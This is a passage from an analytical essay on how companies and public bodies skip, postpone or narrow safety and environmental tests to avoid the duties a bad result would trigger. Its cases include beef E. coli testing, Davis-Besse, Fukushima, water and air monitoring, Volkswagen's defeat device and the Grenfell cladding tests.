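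REACH still lets the company choose how good the data in its dossier will be. As under any rule-out standard, the company has little reason to pay for a more thorough study than it needs to satisfy regulators. The American study of 1984 found that 57 of 170 tests on ordinary industrial chemicals were so inadequate that they needed repeating. Those tests long predate REACH, so they are not evidence about its dossiers, but they show that a file can contain a toxicity study and still leave the basic question open. Much therefore depends on how closely officials check the dossiers and whether a company with poor data actually loses its right to sell.

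### How far does the law reach a company that never tested?

Courts have several ways of dealing with people who choose not to know. In criminal law the main one is wilful blindness, which lets a court treat deliberate ignorance as if it were knowledge. Sarch (2019), in an *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, gives the example of a car company's chief executive who avoids learning about an emissions fraud. A court could punish him as if he had known.

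In its central form, the doctrine applies to someone who suspects the truth and fails to investigate in order to stay ignorant. *Iterated Reckless Ignorance as a Substitute for Knowledge*, a chapter of the same book, points out that the doctrine does not cover people who are merely reckless or negligent about remaining ignorant, and argues that it would be good for courts to go further. The doctrine currently does not cover a company that skips an optional cancer study to save money, with no particular suspicion. It might cover the company if an internal message said "don't run that study, we won't like the answer."

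Even with such a message, a prosecutor would have to prove that the solvent does cause cancer, and may be unable to if nobody has studied it. Wilful blindness also seems a poor fit for section 8(e), which concerns information that a company has obtained. A court can treat the company as if it knew of the danger, but this doesn't give EPA a study to review.

Civil courts can apply a "should have known" standard, which is better suited to untested products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, regardless of why they failed to test. In an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products.

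This duty to test is broad in principle. Wagner cites a legal commentator's list of ways to breach it, drawn from a 1969 appeals decision. The list includes running no tests, leaving out a reasonable alternative test that would have found the defect, sampling too few units, and failing to test under real-life conditions, including foreseeable misuse. A battery maker that tested only half-charged cells in a cool room could well be in breach.

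But a company can breach the duty without having to pay anyone. Lin explains that failure to test is not a ground for a lawsuit by itself, because plaintiffs must show that the failure caused them harm. They may be able to show this after a battery fire by examining the remains, but for the solvent they need the research that the company didn't do. The *Restatement* does not help them, because it leaves the burden of proving causation on the plaintiff (Sanders 2009, *The Controversial Comment C*).

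Plaintiffs can sometimes get around this. Someone who used the solvent may be able to argue that the company should have warned that it *might* cause cancer, without proving that it does. Courts have also eased the burden of proof when a defendant's misconduct left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a Missouri appeals court ruled for people near a chemical plant despite serious gaps in their proof, because the plant had disregarded rules requiring it to monitor and report toxic releases. A company that skips an optional study has broken no such rule and destroyed no records, so it is in a stronger position than Alcolac was.

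### Making ignorance more expensive

Wagner's 1997 proposal would change who has to prove causation. If a company had not done "minimal" testing before it sold a product, courts would presume that the product caused the plaintiff's illness. The plaintiff would have to show only inadequate testing, foreseeable exposure and a serious harm that the product might have caused. The company could then try to prove that the product did not cause the illness. A company whose comprehensive testing had found a low risk would be immune from suit, even if later research showed that the product was harmful. Companies would get five to ten years to prepare.

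Between these two levels, the old rules would still apply. Until experts agreed on a standard, minimal testing might mean a single laboratory test on *Salmonella* bacteria, and a company that had run it would escape the presumption whatever the result. Wagner concedes that a company with a worrying result would have little legal reason to investigate further, because the plaintiff would again need extensive scientific proof. She accepts this weakness because more refined testing rules would be less clear, and breaking them would carry a large penalty.

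The reform would therefore probably move many companies from no test to a weak one. That is still useful because a cheap screening test can help regulators decide what to study next. The promise of immunity might persuade some companies to test fully, but mainly those that expect a good result. Companies with the most cause to worry about their products would have the strongest incentive to do only the minimum testing.

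Critics might also doubt that courts can judge whether a company has tested enough. To address this, Wagner proposes a national checklist of tests, so that judges would not have to design toxicology programmes case by case. Lin worries more about deciding whom to sue, because people come into contact with hundreds of chemicals a day and a sick person may not know which company to blame. If courts accept any plausible link, they could face an unmanageable number of claims, and companies might pay large sums for harm they did not cause.

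Lin would instead let states sue over a failure to test, even if nobody has fallen ill, by treating it as a public nuisance, which is a wrong against the community. The state would ask the court to order testing rather than award damages. But courts and state attorneys general would then be making policy that many people think should be left to elected legislatures. Lin acknowledges this concern but suggests that the threat of lawsuits could push slow agencies to act.

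A different approach is to make the company pay for the research once a dispute has begun. In *The Knowledge Remedy* (2020), Lahav bases such a proposal on the litigation over C8, a chemical DuPont used. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Robert Bilott, negotiated a deal in which DuPont paid for neutral studies. The studies established which cancers were reliably linked to C8 and which were not, and people who had fallen ill could then use them to prove that C8 can cause their disease. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), Wagner builds on Lahav's idea and argues that injury law should make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

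If courts could regularly order such studies, companies would have less reason to skip them, because they might later have to pay for them anyway and would have less control over how they were done. But DuPont paid under a negotiated agreement, and a court would need a legal basis to impose the same remedy on an unwilling company. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, objects that Lahav's proposal does not clearly identify the wrong the company would be putting right. At that stage, nobody has yet shown that the chemical injured anyone, and a failure to test is not by itself grounds for a lawsuit.

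## Do companies skip or postpone tests that could go against them?

Some companies do, but their motive is often hard to establish because skipping a test usually saves money or time as well. The evidence of motive is fairly clear in the American beef industry of the 2000s, where companies objected to a test that others would have paid for.

### Slaughterhouses that would not sell to customers who tested

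Grinders, the companies that make ground beef, often buy trimmings from several slaughterhouses and mix them. Since 1994, the United States has banned the sale of ground beef containing E. coli O157:H7, a strain that can cause kidney failure. If a grinder tests a delivery before mixing it and finds the strain, it knows which slaughterhouse sent the meat. That slaughterhouse may then face a recall of meat it sold to other grinders.

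In October 2009, officials at two large beef grinders told The New York Times that many big slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders who agreed, without a written contract, not to test their deliveries for E. coli (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by Michael Moss and members of the Staff*, 2010). American Foodservice, which ground 365 million pounds of hamburger a year, had stopped testing trimmings a decade earlier because slaughterhouses would not sell to it if it tested. "If I test and it's positive, I put them in a regulatory situation," said its food safety officer, Timothy Biela. After a positive result, the company would have to tell the government, which would trace the meat back to the supplier.

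Costco had tested trimmings since a customer fell ill in 1998, and its food safety director said that Tyson, a large meat company, would not supply Costco because of the testing. Tyson would not respond to that claim, but said that it does not and cannot prohibit grinders from testing. It added that a second test was unnecessary because Tyson already sampled its own trimmings.

The real motive for these refusals seems to be the obligation that a bad result would trigger. The grinder would have paid for the test, so the supplier wasn't saving that money by refusing. A slaughterhouse might also fear a false alarm, but a false alarm is expensive only because it could set off a recall. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from customers describing what their suppliers wanted, and the one supplier that replied denied having such a ban. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center, which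 had written its own series on meat inspection that summer, also listed the refusal to ship to plants that test all incoming beef among the system's problems.

The center adds that the rules had allowed slaughterhouses not to report positive results to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). This may be why a slaughterhouse could be willing to test its own meat but still object to a customer's test, since it could keep its own result private but couldn't control what the customer reported.

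Cargill, one of the largest hamburger makers, tested for E. coli only after grinding and otherwise relied on its suppliers' tests. But it used its own tests to check suppliers for salmonella, and over a year and a half it suspended three of their plants for excessive levels. USDA did not ban the sale of salmonella-tainted meat to the general public, so a positive salmonella test had much milder legal consequences than a positive E. coli test. One would expect this pattern if legal consequences discouraged testing, but salmonella is also easier to find. In meat from one of Cargill's suppliers, tests for the federal school lunch programme had found salmonella 48 times since 2005 and E. coli only three times, so a buyer learned more from the money it spent on salmonella tests.

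In May 2007 Cargill found E. coli in finished hamburger and could not tell which supplier was responsible, because it had already mixed the meat. That autumn its patties made an estimated 940 people ill, and it recalled 844,812 pounds of hamburger. Investigators traced the illnesses to Cargill, but neither Cargill nor USDA managed to trace the contamination to a particular slaughterhouse. Mixing untested meat keeps *q*, the chance of being caught in the cost model, low for each slaughterhouse, even when many people fall ill and the hamburger maker is known.

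A second outbreak followed in 2009, and investigators traced it to Fairbank Farms, a producer that had stopped testing its ingredients years earlier under pressure from suppliers. The recall covered about 545,699 pounds of beef, according to CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of E. coli O157:H7 Infections Associated with Beef* (2009). Marler (2009), in *New York Times – Fairbanks Farms did not test trim for E. coli?*, quotes Moss's report on the case and the company's reply. Fairbank Farms said it required slaughterhouses to test their trimmings and sampled its own finished beef as often as every ten minutes. All of those tests were negative during the period in question. Testing deliveries might not have caught the contamination either, but the company said it was now considering such tests.

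Most grinders rarely tested deliveries, and many may simply have wanted to save money. In a USDA survey of more than 2,000 plants after the Cargill outbreak, only 6% of grinders said they tested incoming ingredients at least four times a year, and half did not test their finished beef. The industry argued that required testing would unfairly burden small producers and that slaughterhouses already tested. Pressure from suppliers and the cost of testing could each explain these low numbers, and the survey results that Moss reports don't show how much each contributed.

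USDA had the power to require testing but chose to recommend it. In October 2007 it advised processors to run at least a few tests a year to check the slaughterhouses' own results. After the industry objected, it let suppliers run these checks on themselves, which defeated much of the purpose. In an August 2008 draft guideline, USDA again urged grinders to test before grinding, but the guideline was still a draft when Moss wrote. A senior USDA official said that the department had to consider the effect on companies as well as public health. Since 2016, businesses that grind raw beef have had to keep records of which suppliers' meat went into each lot. The records make it easier to trace contamination back to a slaughterhouse, but the rule does not require testing.

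### Homes that nobody has tested for lead

American law gives home sellers and landlords a similar reason to prefer that nobody test. For most homes built before 1978, they must disclose any lead paint they know about and hand over any reports they have, but they don't have to test for it. An owner without a report can truthfully say they know of no lead paint. Like the duty to report chemical hazards, this duty depends on what the owner knows, and it applies to millions of ordinary people as well as companies.

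The law lets a buyer arrange a lead inspection, normally within ten days, before the purchase becomes binding. The buyer has no reason to avoid a bad result, but the seller might. If the buyer finds lead, shows the seller the report and walks away, the seller has to disclose the finding to the next buyer. A seller with two similar offers may therefore prefer the buyer who waives the inspection, much as a slaughterhouse prefers the grinder who does not test.

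The lead paint rule is a clear example of the incentive, but it is weak evidence of how many owners skip a test for this reason. Many would not pay for an inspection anyway, or would assume that intact paint is harmless. A count of untested homes would include owners who never considered testing, so a good study would have to compare testing rates in similar homes with and without the duty to disclose.

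### The inspection that Davis-Besse postponed

The company that ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio postponed a test that was itself very expensive. The lid of the plant's steel reactor vessel is about six inches thick, and 69 tubes, called nozzles, pass through it. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode the lid if it leaks through a cracked nozzle. In 2001 the operator of a similar plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks of a kind that could make a nozzle break off. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait.

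GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that the operators of all the highly susceptible reactors except Davis-Besse and one other submitted plans to inspect by the deadline. The inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down by the deadline but then agreed to a compromise date of February 16.

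The inspection found the cracked nozzles that the NRC's staff had expected, and also an unexpected hole in the lid the size of a pineapple. Acid had corroded the lid down to a thin steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated preliminarily that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

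FirstEnergy's reason for wanting the delay came up in the trial of David Geisen, one of the plant's engineering managers. The appeals court's opinion, which NRC (2010) attached to a filing, states that the company wanted to keep the plant running because of the costs of an early shutdown. Geisen's superior testified that stopping months before the end of a fuel cycle would have had "quite severe" consequences, and he mentioned wasted fuel, cost, radiation exposure and the effect on morale of a shutdown at Christmas.

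In the cost model, FirstEnergy's delay was mostly about *k*, the cost of the test, and only secondarily about *C*, the cost of the duty that follows a bad result. FirstEnergy had agreed to inspect within a few months anyway, so the delay could not have hidden a bad result for long. The company might still have wanted to make any repairs during a planned shutdown, but the trial evidence is mainly about the cost of shutting down early.

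Optimism also played a part. In a June 2001 memorandum, plant staff calculated that Davis-Besse would need about 2.5 more years of operation to reach the degradation seen at Oconee. In a later risk analysis, FirstEnergy assumed that the 1996 inspection had shown the nozzles to be free of leaks and that no crack could therefore have begun before then. It concluded that, in the worst case, a crack would take seven and a half years to become dangerous.

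### What the earlier inspections had missed

The 1996 inspection could not support that conclusion. Limits on radiation exposure kept it to an hour, and workers had to push a camera through five-by-seven-inch holes, from which they could not see the top of the lid, where four of the five cracked nozzles that the court describes were located. A government expert who later reviewed the recordings found that in 1996 workers had seen 28 of the 69 nozzles well enough to meet the standard the NRC set in 2001. That number fell to 18 in 1998 and 5 in 2000, as boric acid deposits built up and blocked the view.

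These inspections matter more than the postponement because the NRC's investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, while the reactor ran for about seven weeks past the deadline. After the 1996 inspection, an engineer suggested cutting access doors, but the plant never did so. In 2000, another engineer found the deposits reason enough to put a hold on restarting the reactor. Geisen lifted the hold, writing that the lid would be cleaned before the restart, but workers did not remove all the deposits.

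None of this proves that managers feared what a better inspection would show. Cleaning the lid took time and exposed workers to radiation, and earlier leaks from other parts above the lid gave engineers a harmless-looking explanation for the deposits. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons from the case, reports that a task force blamed the owner for failing to give safety issues proper attention. The task force also blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. Such neglect can leave a company as unaware of a problem as deliberately avoiding an inspection would.

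Once the NRC asked about past inspections, people at the plant misrepresented them. They claimed in one letter that workers had inspected 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996. An NRC employee testified that Geisen showed officials parts of the 1996 and 1998 recordings but did not play the 2000 tape, saying it was "even worse". A jury convicted Geisen of concealing facts and making false statements. The judge had told jurors they could convict on the basis of deliberate ignorance, also known as wilful blindness, and the appeals court upheld that instruction in 2010. But the trial judge called it "a close case", and the jury acquitted a contractor tried alongside Geisen. The convictions were for what Geisen told the NRC, not for the request for a delay or the poor inspections of the lid.

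The company also agreed in 2006 to $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects to defer prosecution, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). It had already paid a civil penalty of $5.45 million, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The Justice Department said the settlement reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. But a penalty that only cancels the gain is a weak deterrent when the violation might never be found, and workers found this hole only by chance, when a cracked nozzle moved. The $640 million cost of the shutdown is probably a stronger deterrent for other plant owners.

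### Why the regulator agreed to wait

According to GAO, the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order Davis-Besse to shut down for breaking its operating rules, which allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel or its nozzles. But it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down and inspecting it. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The NRC did not consider this enough. EPA had a similar problem with untested chemicals before 2016.

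The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the delay "in large part". The NRC's chairman rejected this finding in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He said that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that waiting until February posed no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He also denied that the NRC required absolute proof, saying the draft order rested on a different legal basis, the need for reasonable assurance of public safety.

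GAO found no records that would settle the dispute over the NRC's motive, but it was more critical of the reasoning behind the decision. The NRC had estimated the chance of a nozzle accident at about 1 in 50 a year and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at about 1 in 370, so the chance of core damage was about 1 in 18,500 a year. GAO's consultants thought this figure was too low and very uncertain, but even this figure exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. Meserve is right that the staff can't fairly be blamed for not knowing about the hole. But the poor quality of the earlier inspections was a reason to look sooner, and the staff had to judge those inspections largely from what FirstEnergy told them.

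France had already dealt with cracked nozzles by requiring extensive inspections at every refuelling, with the insulation that hid the lid removed. Plants that found signs of cracking had to inspect even more often, which became so expensive that operators replaced the lids instead. A bad result was costly in France too, but operators could not avoid it by skipping the inspection.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

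TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, already had a bad result when it asked for another study. In 2008 it estimated that a tsunami of about 15.7 metres could hit the plant, whose main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. The estimate relied on a government earthquake panel's 2002 assessment, which many specialists considered uncertain. That July Sakae Muto, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask a committee of Japan's civil engineering society which earthquakes the company should plan for. TEPCO did not build defences against a wave of that size in the meantime, and it did not give the regulator the figure until March 7, 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

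Asking for a second opinion on an uncertain estimate can be reasonable. What a company does while it waits matters more, and Japanese courts have disagreed about what TEPCO's executives had to do. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence, largely because it did not consider the 2002 assessment reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant. The Supreme Court let the acquittals of Muto and one of the others stand in 2025. In a separate shareholder suit, the district court ruled in 2022 that four former executives owed TEPCO about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but a higher court reversed that ruling in 2025.

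TEPCO had financial reasons to hesitate. An earthquake in 2007 had shut down its largest nuclear plant, and accepting the estimate could have meant expensive construction at Fukushima and pressure to close that plant until the work was done. In October 2012, TEPCO acknowledged that it had feared stronger measures against severe accidents would encourage lawsuits and lead to demands for shutdowns. This is unusually direct evidence that a company worried about the consequences of admitting a danger, but it concerns severe-accident measures in general and does not show that Muto commissioned the 2008 study for that reason. Muto said the estimate needed expert review, and both motives could have influenced him.

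## How do companies narrow a test they have to run?

A company or agency that has to run a test usually still decides some of the details, such as where and when to take samples. In the cost model, a fine for skipping the test only pushed the company towards the weakest test the rule allowed, and it can use these choices to weaken the test. Much of the best evidence comes from testing of drinking water and air, where the tester is often a public body that would itself bear the consequences of a bad result.

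### Adding clean samples

American water suppliers test regularly for coliforms, a group of mostly harmless bacteria whose presence suggests that dirt or sewage may be getting into the pipes. Under the federal rule that applied until March 2016, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, a supplier that took at least 40 samples a month broke the limit if more than 5% of them were positive. A supplier that found coliforms in 3 of 40 samples, or 7.5%, would therefore have broken it. If the supplier then took 20 more samples and all of them were clean, it would have 3 positives in 60, which is exactly 5% and within the limit, even though the water was no better than before.

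Extra samples normally make a test stronger, but they can weaken this one because the limit is a percentage and the supplier can decide to continue after seeing the first results. But the extra samples may also contain coliforms. If 7.5% of the water the supplier might sample contains them, 20 random samples will all be clean only about 21% of the time. The supplier's chances are much better if the contamination has already passed, or if it knows which taps are likely to be clean.

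*Sampling out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) used monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003 to examine whether systems took extra samples to avoid violations. The systems most likely to avoid a violation by taking extra samples were also the most likely to take them. A significant number of additional violations would have occurred if systems had taken only the samples the law required. *Beyond Violations* (Poli, Couleau and colleagues, 2026) adds that the extra sampling in the 2009 study was concentrated in months when a system had already found contamination.

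The suppliers with the most to gain from taking extra samples after an early positive were the most likely to do it. A conscientious supplier might also take more samples to find out how far the problem had spread, but that would not explain this pattern. Some small suppliers had little to gain because the rule allowed only one positive below 40 samples a month, however many samples were clean. A small supplier with two positives therefore couldn't dilute them unless it brought its total up to 40. The study is good evidence that the rule itself led to some of the extra sampling, although it was not an experiment and the suppliers may have differed in other ways.

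Brazil allows suppliers that serve at least 20,000 people to have up to 5% positive samples. Poli and colleagues studied 5,565 municipalities from 2010 to 2022. About 45% of those that reported data took more samples than the rules prescribed, and they reported fewer violations than municipalities that took exactly the prescribed number. They may have taken extra samples to dilute bad results, or they may have had better water. Brazilian suppliers must also take further samples after any positive, which raises the total. Poli and colleagues conclude that they can't separate these explanations with their data, so the finding is consistent with dilution but doesn't prove it. Municipalities that took too few samples reported more violations than the others, which looks more like a shortage of money or staff than an attempt to hide bad water.

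These choices also limit what researchers can learn from official records. Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Water Works*, list strategic measurement among the weaknesses of federal data on water violations. They instead collected 266 million individual readings, which avoid several other problems with the violation data but can't show what a supplier would have found at a tap it chose not to test.

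Under EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013), several coliform detections no longer count as a monthly violation. Instead, the supplier must look for the cause and correct it. The 5% threshold still triggers this assessment, according to J. J. Keller's *Coliform treatment technique triggers and assessment requirements* (2022). A supplier can still benefit from diluting its results, but probably less than before, because the duty it avoids is lighter.

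The current rule also counts extra samples only if they follow the supplier's existing written plan of sampling sites and represent the water throughout the system, according to eCFR's *General monitoring requirements for all public water systems*. Suppliers must also spread their sampling over the month, except for small ones that use only groundwater. A supplier therefore can't make up for a bad month by sampling the cleanest tap on the last day, though it can still take more samples at the planned sites. A state also can't discard a positive sample just because later ones were clean. It needs a specific reason, such as a laboratory error, and if it relies on its own judgment that the sample did not reflect the water in the system, it must explain this in a publicly available document.

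### Choosing which homes count

Lead in tap water comes mostly from the pipes and fittings of individual buildings, so which homes a supplier tests can matter more than how many samples it takes. Federal law uses the 90th percentile of the samples, the level that about nine in ten do not exceed. If this level is above 0.015 milligrams per litre, the supplier must take costly corrective steps and notify the public. If it is above 0.005, the supplier must keep testing frequently.

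In Flint, Michigan, removing two samples brought the city's official lead result below the threshold. The city had changed its water source in 2014 without adding treatment to control corrosion, and lead from old pipes entered the water. In the first half of 2015, the city collected 71 samples, of which 8 were above 0.015 milligrams per liter. That is 11%, enough to put the 90th percentile over the threshold. State environmental officials then had the city remove two of the eight, which left 6 high samples out of 69, or 9%, and an official 90th percentile of 0.011.

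The officials had a reason for each removal. One home had a water filter, and the other address was not a residence. But a filter normally lowers the lead in a sample, and the sample from that home contained about seven times the threshold level. The removals had a clear effect on the calculation, but that doesn't prove why the officials wanted them. The state agency that was supposed to enforce the rule made the decision.

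Lead reports from other places also contained suspicious figures. *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* (Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) examined results that fell exactly on the federal threshold of 0.015. Laboratories that round their figures will produce many such results, so the study developed a method to separate ordinary rounding from manipulation. According to UMass Amherst's summary of the findings for 2011 to 2020, *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*, about 3% of medium-sized systems and 0.5% of small ones reported levels rounded exactly to the threshold before the Flint emergency of 2016. That was more than chance would easily explain. Among small systems, the pattern was concentrated in Alabama. After the emergency, such reports almost disappeared.

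The timing suggests that many of these figures depended on how closely people were watching. But the Flint crisis could also have led suppliers to change their water treatment or laboratories, and the study does not allege fraud. It also can't show whether a supplier got its figure by rounding down, choosing safer homes or collecting the water differently.

EPA responded to Flint with guidance against sampling lower-risk homes and against collection methods that lower the reading, such as running the taps the evening before. It then revised the rule in 2021 and 2024. Under the 2021 version, suppliers must prioritize homes with lead service lines, the pipes that connect a house to the water main, and residents must fill wide-mouthed bottles, which allow a normal flow of water. At these homes the supplier tests the fifth litre from the tap, because the first has often been sitting in the indoor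 plumbing rather than the lead pipe. The 2024 version uses the higher of the first-litre and fifth-litre readings, lowers the threshold to 0.010 milligrams per litre, and gave suppliers three years to comply.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

Testers can narrow a test by choosing when to run it, as well as where. Under the Clean Air Act, a county whose air contains too many fine particles can face stricter permit requirements for its factories and, if violations persist, can lose federal highway money. States run the monitors, so in this case governments, rather than companies, have a reason to avoid a bad result.

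Measuring particles every day costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. Many sites therefore used the six-day schedule, and EPA published the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. At 1,193 sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013, the air was on average 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% if the previous month's reading had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap if recent readings had been far below it.

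The monitoring schedule is by far the most plausible cause of the gap, because hardly anything else that affects air pollution follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule. These were areas near sites that measured every day, and areas near more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Across 490 site closures, the gap was about 2.1% while the sites were operating and vanished after they closed, mainly because pollution rose on the former monitoring days.

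It is less clear who was responsible. A single factory would seldom know the county's readings for the previous month, and in a county with many polluters it could do little about them alone. Local governments had the readings and could issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. In data from 346 areas, such warnings were 10% more likely on monitoring days. Zou estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings probably explain only part of the gap. Counties with large gaps also tended to have many jobs in wood products, an industry whose plants often have spare capacity and can more easily move production to another day. This correlation doesn't show that those plants moved production.

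At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. More frequent testing seems to have removed most of the benefit of planning around the tests, although Zou found some signs of a response at those with no daily monitor nearby.

### Monitors that stop before bad days

A daily air monitor can miss the most polluted days if somebody turns it off. EPA typically requires each monitor to deliver at least 75% of its scheduled data per quarter, and it leaves missing days out of the average. In a hypothetical quarter, a monitor records 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on 80 days and 40 on the other 10. The average is 15.1, just above the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. If the monitor is off for the 10 worst days, the average falls to 12, and the monitor still delivers 89% of its data.

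*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with a pollution monitor in Jersey City that recorded nothing for 13 days in September 2013. During that time, officials deliberately closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge, causing huge traffic jams nearby. EPA blamed the gap on faulty equipment. But the monitor also missed more data than usual around the 21 pollution alerts in the study, which covered 2007 to 2014. It normally delivered data on 88% of days, and this rate fell by about a third on alert days. Local authorities base these alerts on their own forecasts, so they knew that bad air was likely. When the researchers assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the trials produced as large a change over the week around an alert.

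They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, and 11.7% showed a statistically unusual change around alerts. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some of the changes seem to be real, but the flagged monitors probably include many that nobody manipulated. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Most of the flagged monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area but very few of the many in Chicago. A monitor was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged if its county was already violating an air standard.

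Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors and atmospheric models to estimate what the flagged monitors had missed. Fine particles would have exceeded 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days and the daily limit of 35 on 2.7% of them. The missing days make the recorded average too low, whatever caused them. EPA officials suggested that local agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an expected pollution episode. The researchers could not predict the missing days from the weather, which makes simple equipment trouble less likely but doesn't rule out maintenance. The higher rate in counties that violate the standards points towards avoidance, though agencies in places with dirtier air may also have more reason to prepare. The study therefore fits the pattern of avoidance but doesn't prove intent. Zou could trace the gap to the schedule itself, so that study doesn't need to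 prove intent.

### Making the product perform during the test

A company can also leave the test unchanged and make the product behave differently during it. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected the conditions of an official laboratory test and fully turned on the emission controls only under those conditions. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted to the software in 2015 and pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017, so its motive is known from its own admissions rather than inferred from statistics. The laboratory readings were accurate, but Volkswagen committed fraud by hiding the software from regulators.

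Cladding and insulation makers had more room to choose what they tested. In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) examined how Celotex, Kingspan and Arconic had tested and sold the materials on its walls. For buildings over 18 metres tall, official guidance generally called for insulation that hardly burns. Makers of more combustible insulation could still meet the guidance if a complete wall containing their product passed a large fire test. A pass covered only walls built like the one tested.

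Celotex made most of Grenfell Tower's insulation. In early 2014, a test wall with this product failed. For a second test a few months later, Celotex added fire-resistant boards near the sensors that decided the result, and the wall passed. Neither the test report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the boards. The inquiry found that Celotex had set out to mislead its customers and that the laboratory that ran the test was complicit. (A laboratory that depends on the companies it tests for business has an incentive to help them pass.) Celotex replied that independent tests since the fire had shown that the wall in its marketing met the safety criteria, and that the wall at Grenfell was substantially different. If so, the marketed wall might have passed without the boards, but Celotex could not have known this in 2014.

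Kingspan, whose product made up a small part of the insulation, relied on an old result. A wall containing its K15 insulation passed the test in 2005, and Kingspan changed the composition of K15 the following year. Walls with K15 performed disastrously in further tests in 2007 and 2008. Kingspan kept using the 2005 pass to sell K15 as suitable for tall buildings, whatever the rest of the wall was made of, and according to the inquiry it knew this claim was false. The company has acknowledged "wholly unacceptable" failings in part of its British insulation business, but noted that the inquiry did not find that they had caused the tragedy.

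Arconic made Grenfell Tower's outer panels, which had a flammable plastic core and were the main reason the fire spread so fast. Builders could rivet the panels on as flat sheets or fold them into box-like cassettes, as they were at Grenfell. French tests had shown by 2005 that the cassettes burned far more dangerously. Arconic did not show that result to the British certifier, whose 2008 certificate gave the panels a good fire rating without distinguishing between the two forms. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger. Arconic denied misleading anyone and said the product was safe to use and legal to sell.

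The inquiry could read internal messages and question employees, so its evidence about motive is much stronger than the water and air data. But it investigated these companies because of a disaster, so its findings are weak evidence of how often other manufacturers do the same. Celotex's case also differs from the other two, because the boards made its test easier to pass. Tests of Kingspan's and Arconic's products did reveal the danger, but the companies used more favourable results to sell those products.

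### Trying again until the test is clean

A company that may repeat a test and count only the best result can sometimes pass without changing the test or the product. Suppose a test catches a certain danger 70% of the time, so a dangerous product has a 30% chance of passing a single run. If the company can try three times and needs only one clean run, the product fails only if all three runs catch the danger. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the product passes about 66% of the time. In general, if each run catches the danger with probability *d*, the chance of passing at least once in *m* attempts is 1 − *d*^*m*.

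| Number of runs | Chance of passing if one clean run is enough | Chance of passing if every run must be clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |

More runs can make a test stronger or weaker, depending on how the rule combines the results. If a company needs only one pass in three independent attempts, a test that catches the danger 90% of the time would still pass a dangerous product 27% of the time. A company that reports only the passing run could describe it accurately and still leave a regulator with little idea of the risk.

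Allowing retests also has a reasonable purpose. If a test wrongly fails 10% of safe products, requiring three clean runs would reject 27% of them, while requiring one clean run in three attempts would reject only 0.1%. And if a company has repaired the fault between attempts, the earlier failure no longer describes the product.

The calculation assumes that each run's result depends on chance and is independent of the others. If a wall burns the same way every time, the company has to change something to get a different result, as Celotex did when it added the boards.

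## How do companies redefine a product or a result so that no duty applies?

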